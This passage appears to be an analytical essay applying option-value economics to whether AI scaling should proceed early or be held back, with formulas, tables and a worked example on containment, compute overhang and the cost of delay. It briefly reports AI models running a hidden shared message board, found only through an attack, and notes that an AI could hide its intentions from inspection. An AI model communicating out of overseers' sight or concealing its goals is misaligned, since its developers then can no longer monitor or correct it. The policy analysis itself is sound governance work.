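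Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to environmental damage in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it in detail to business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory today loses the chance to see how the market develops before deciding. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (2005), Pindyck counts that lost chance as part of the factory's cost.

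The lost chance can be worth as much as the investment itself. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modelled a government that can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to stop some pollution. The harm from the pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. The government should act only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost by a factor of

γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

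Here *r* is the discount rate, α is the average yearly growth of the harm and σ is the size of its random changes. With a 4% discount rate and no average growth, the factor is 1.4 when random changes are 10% a year, 2 when they are 20% and 3.7 when they are 40%. So it may still be better to delay a policy that looks worth three times its cost.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

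Pindyck's main concern was global warming, where acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. If a government makes power stations install expensive equipment and warming then proves mild, the money can't be recovered. That is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, and some of the damage they do is permanent, which is a reason to act now. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out both reasons.

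Economists disagree about which reason is stronger. According to Pindyck, Charles Kolstad found in 1992 that if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should pollute at first. If some of the costs were unrecoverable, uncertainty could push the decision either way. In Pindyck's own models, more uncertainty always meant more delay, because adopting the policy committed society to all its future costs, while waiting a little longer added only a little pollution. The effect was weaker when the pollution took longer to disappear. Pindyck conceded that treating every cost as unrecoverable might be extreme. Saphores and Carr found instead that society should cut emissions immediately if uncertainty is large enough.

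The choice between scaling AI early and holding it back has the same structure.

| Choice | What people can't easily undo | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scale early | Methods that others have learned, models that others have copied, and lost research time | Slow down, if governments are able and willing |
| Hold back | Deaths that advanced AI might have prevented, and leads lost to less careful rivals | Resume scaling, with more idle chips than before |

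Pindyck's reason for delay counts against a cap on training only to the extent that the cap causes losses nobody can recover. Most of the cost to companies ends when the government lifts the cap, so a short cap is close to Kolstad's first case, in which uncertainty favours restraint. A long cap fits that case less well, because more people die waiting for the benefits of AI and more chips pile up.

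### The case for holding back

If governments hold back scaling and later learn that AI was safe, companies can still train the same models a few years late. Early scaling is harder to undo because it brings forward the methods and models that Barnett rated almost impossible to take back. Davidson, at Forethought, uses similar reasoning about reversibility to argue for limiting chips before software.

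Governments can also keep the option of stopping without using it. Barnett recommends that they limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage those buyers to rent computing power remotely instead. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would be unlikely to accept inspections. If AI turned out to be safe, little would be lost by having taken these measures. Wanting to keep the option of stopping therefore justifies less than a pause, since a government can prepare to stop AI development and still let companies scale in the meantime.

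Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a formal argument for going slowly. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove harmful, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so the best plan is to start with the industries where harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

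An industry should adopt the new technology when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the yearly gain from switching. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the industry. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which the harm would appear, and η is the chance that the industry would be stuck with it. Their product is the yearly chance of being trapped. The bracket is the loss if that happens, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output, both continuing for ever. The growth rates are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate.

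In a made-up example, the new technology starts 10% better than the old one and improves 3% a year, while the old one improves 1% a year. The new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after ten years on average and does damage worth twice what the technology produces. An industry using it when the harm appears has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. With a 5% discount rate, the industry should wait almost eleven years before adopting it.

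If the new technology improves 4% a year instead, the industry should wait almost thirteen years. The wait is longer because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it is harmful, and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay matters less. The final journal version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) limits this result to technologies whose potential damage is large.

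In the model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. If the government can't set a different tax for each industry, it can ban the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Staged scaling applies the same idea to the size of training runs. But the model is about using a technology, and companies can train a dangerous AI before anyone outside has used it.

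### The case for scaling early

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Their result depends on this assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if people discover harms by using AI. Faster adoption then has the advantage of revealing the harms sooner, and this advantage is larger if people can stop using the AI afterwards.

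Events in 2026 give Gans's argument some support. OpenAI learned of its models' shared message board only through the attack on Hugging Face, and more years of theory might not have revealed it. In that case, though, OpenAI could halt the training run. The argument is weaker for a model whose weights have leaked, and it fails if the first serious harm is the catastrophe.

Since a slower path would provide the same information later, early scaling has an advantage only if the date matters. The date might matter because it affects how many spare chips there are. If the first AGI appears when nearly every chip is in use, no rival could suddenly run a project a hundred times larger, so leaders who see an alarming test result could spend months deciding what to do. If the same result came after a long cap, they might have to decide within days. This is the strongest option-value argument for early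 scaling, because scarce chips would keep the option of slowing down open for longer. It fails if companies keep building chip factories and data centres as they scale, as they have done so far.

Governments may also lose the chance of a useful pause by pausing too soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong. If a pause comes years before the danger, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Even calling for a pause can have this effect, since people take a repeated warning less seriously after a few years without a catastrophe. Gloor's view that slowing too early "might still be fine" does not account for this risk.

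### The cost of delay to people now alive

Bostrom's main argument is that people would die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved, which writers on overhangs seldom mention. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

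In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above

1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

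Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*, the launch date that gives people now alive the most years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the current yearly risk of death (1/40) and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 25%.

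| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 19% |
| 20% | 4.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1% |

During a one-year delay, 2.5% of people die, and three quarters of them would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a year of research lowers the risk by about 1.8 percentage points, or 7% of its starting value. If research lowers the risk much faster than that, a short delay achieves most of what a long one would, so the longest delays are worthwhile at rates between these two.

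Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time between its creation and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and get help from it. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it.

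This partly supports early scaling, though Bostrom notes that the date of AGI may be hard to change and that small changes to the later pause probably matter more. A pause that short would also create only a modest overhang, about 2.5-fold after one year compared with 16-fold after three. But the burst of safety progress is an assumption, and no data support its size or length. The formula also leaves out how early scaling might change the speed of takeoff.

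A larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and his own 2003 paper showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if those generations count and the delay lowers the risk. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong opens with a warning that he has left out important factors, but a reader there still expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

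In one of Bostrom's models, developers decide when to launch based on safety tests rather than fixing a date in advance. They start out not knowing whether their AGI's chance of causing catastrophe is 1%, 99% or something in between. They work on its safety and test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

The tests in this model are crude. A few are usually enough to expose a system with a 95% risk, which passes only one test in twenty. But developers would need many tests to tell a 20% risk from a 10% risk, because those systems pass 80% and 90% of the time. Testing still improved the expected result, though Bostrom adds that it can do this only if leaders are willing to let the results change their decision.

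### Could a pause become permanent?

A pause keeps options open only if governments eventually lift it. Some bans end quickly, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments did, but others outlast their purpose. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In 2023, one critic of an indefinite pause gave a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

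The critic gave two reasons for thinking that a temporary pause would tend to continue. If developers had to prove that a new system was safe before the pause could end, they might not manage it for decades, since an AI could hide its intentions even from close inspection. The overhang would also discourage governments from lifting the pause. Officials who expected a sudden jump in capability would put off the decision, and the possible jump would be larger the next time they considered it.

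The same critic argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Chips and methods become cheaper every year. Even if a ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress might cancel the increase. Without extreme surveillance, the pause would eventually fail, which makes a permanent pause less likely. Someone who replied thought Western countries would never accept that much surveillance, and that most of the benefit would come from shorter pauses.

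The danger also depends on who is pausing. A company that pauses alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts, but Bostrom warns that a strictly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. The leaders in charge might keep postponing the launch. A fixed end date or a ceiling that rises by default would help, because officials would have to act to extend the pause rather than to end it.

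### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose early scaling carries a 25% risk of catastrophe. Holding back carries a 10% risk if governments contain the overhang, and 40% if containment fails and companies use the chips all at once. Let *c* be the chance that containment works (one minus the *q* used earlier). The table shows how the choice depends on what people can do later. Each pair of risks lists scaling early first and holding back second.

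| What people can do later | If governments succeed | If governments fail | Holding back is safer if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% or 10% | 25% or 40% | 0.50 |
| Resume scaling when containment is failing | 25% or 10% | 25% or 28% | 0.17 |
| Slow down after scaling early | 15% or 10% | 25% or 40% | 0.75 |
| Both | 15% or 10% | 25% or 28% | 0.375 |

If nobody can change course, holding back lowers risk by 15 percentage points when containment works and raises it by 15 when containment fails. Holding back is therefore safer only if containment is more likely to work than to fail.

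Now suppose governments can see that containment is failing and let companies resume scaling in time. The risk is then 28%, compared with 25% if they had never held back, because rivals have gained ground and some idle chips have built up. In this case, holding back adds only 3 percentage points of risk when it fails and still removes 15 when it works. It is the safer choice when 15*c* is greater than 3(1 − *c*), or when *c* is above one sixth, so a one in five chance of success would be enough to justify trying.

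In the third row, nobody can leave a failing containment in time, but people who scaled early can slow down during takeoff and cut their risk to 15%. The example gives them the same chance *c* of managing it, because a government that can enforce one kind of limit can probably enforce the other. Holding back lowers risk by 5 points when governments are capable and raises it by 15 when they aren't, so it is the safer choice only if *c* is above three quarters. If people can both leave a failing containment and slow down during takeoff, holding back lowers risk by 5 points or raises it by 3, and *c* only has to be above three eighths.

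The two options help in opposite circumstances. Being able to resume lowers the risk by 12 points when containment fails, and being able to slow down later lowers it by 10 points when governments succeed. Someone who distrusts governments should therefore put little weight on a late slowdown and a lot on being able to resume.

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the 28%. If resuming were no more dangerous than scaling early, holding back would be safer whenever containment had any chance of working, as in Arrow and Fisher's case. Being able to resume helps less as the figure approaches 40%.

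The example counts only the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that holding back takes three years and that we also count ordinary deaths during that time, as Bostrom does. At his rate, about 7% of people now alive would die before AGI arrived. Someone alive today would have a 75% chance of surviving through the launch with early scaling. With holding back, the chance would be 83% if containment worked and 56% if it failed. In the first row, the probability of containment working needed to favor holding back rises from 0.50 to 0.69. In the second row, it rises from 0.17 to 0.49 if companies resumed only after the full three years.

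A permanent pause could matter even more. It would count as a success in the table, since an AI that nobody builds can't cause a catastrophe. But for someone who thinks losing superintelligence forever would be as bad as a catastrophe, a 10% chance that successful containment becomes permanent raises the first bar from 0.50 to 0.71. At 20%, holding back is never the better choice for them, however likely containment is to work. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that comparison, but it shows why the two sides can agree about the chips and still disagree about a pause.

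### When an option is worth little

An option to change course is useless if nobody learns anything before it expires. Governments would need to see signs that containment was failing, such as hidden chips or permitted models improving too quickly, while they could still respond. If the first sign was a rival's superintelligence, the risk would be 40% and the bar would return to 0.50. Pindyck mentions a similar result in environmental economics, where uncertainty about a catastrophe that arrives at random has very little effect on the best policy beyond raising the discount rate.

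A warning can also come too late to help much. If idle chips had already pushed the risk of resuming from 28% to 35%, the bar in the second row would rise from 0.17 to 0.40. Gan's model of an agreement implies that the problem gets worse over time, because the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate. Early scaling has the same problem if, as Barnett warned, nobody recognises the point of no return in time.

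False alarms also reduce the value of being able to resume. Suppose governments notice every failure but abandon half of the containments that would have worked. The average risk after successful containment then rises from 10% to 19%, and the bar rises from 0.17 to 0.33.

Finally, people may have an option and not use it. The 2026 pauses lasted weeks, so a government or company able to slow down during takeoff might not do so for long enough to matter. If those who could slow down did so only one time in five, the bar with both options would fall from 0.375 to 0.19. Companies are much more likely to use the option to resume, because they make money by scaling, and they may even use it at the first excuse, while containment is still working. Governments might not resume if they grow afraid of the chips that have piled up under a cap. To keep that option, they would have to decide before the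 cap begins what evidence would justify lifting it, and raise the cap often enough that lifting it never means a large jump.
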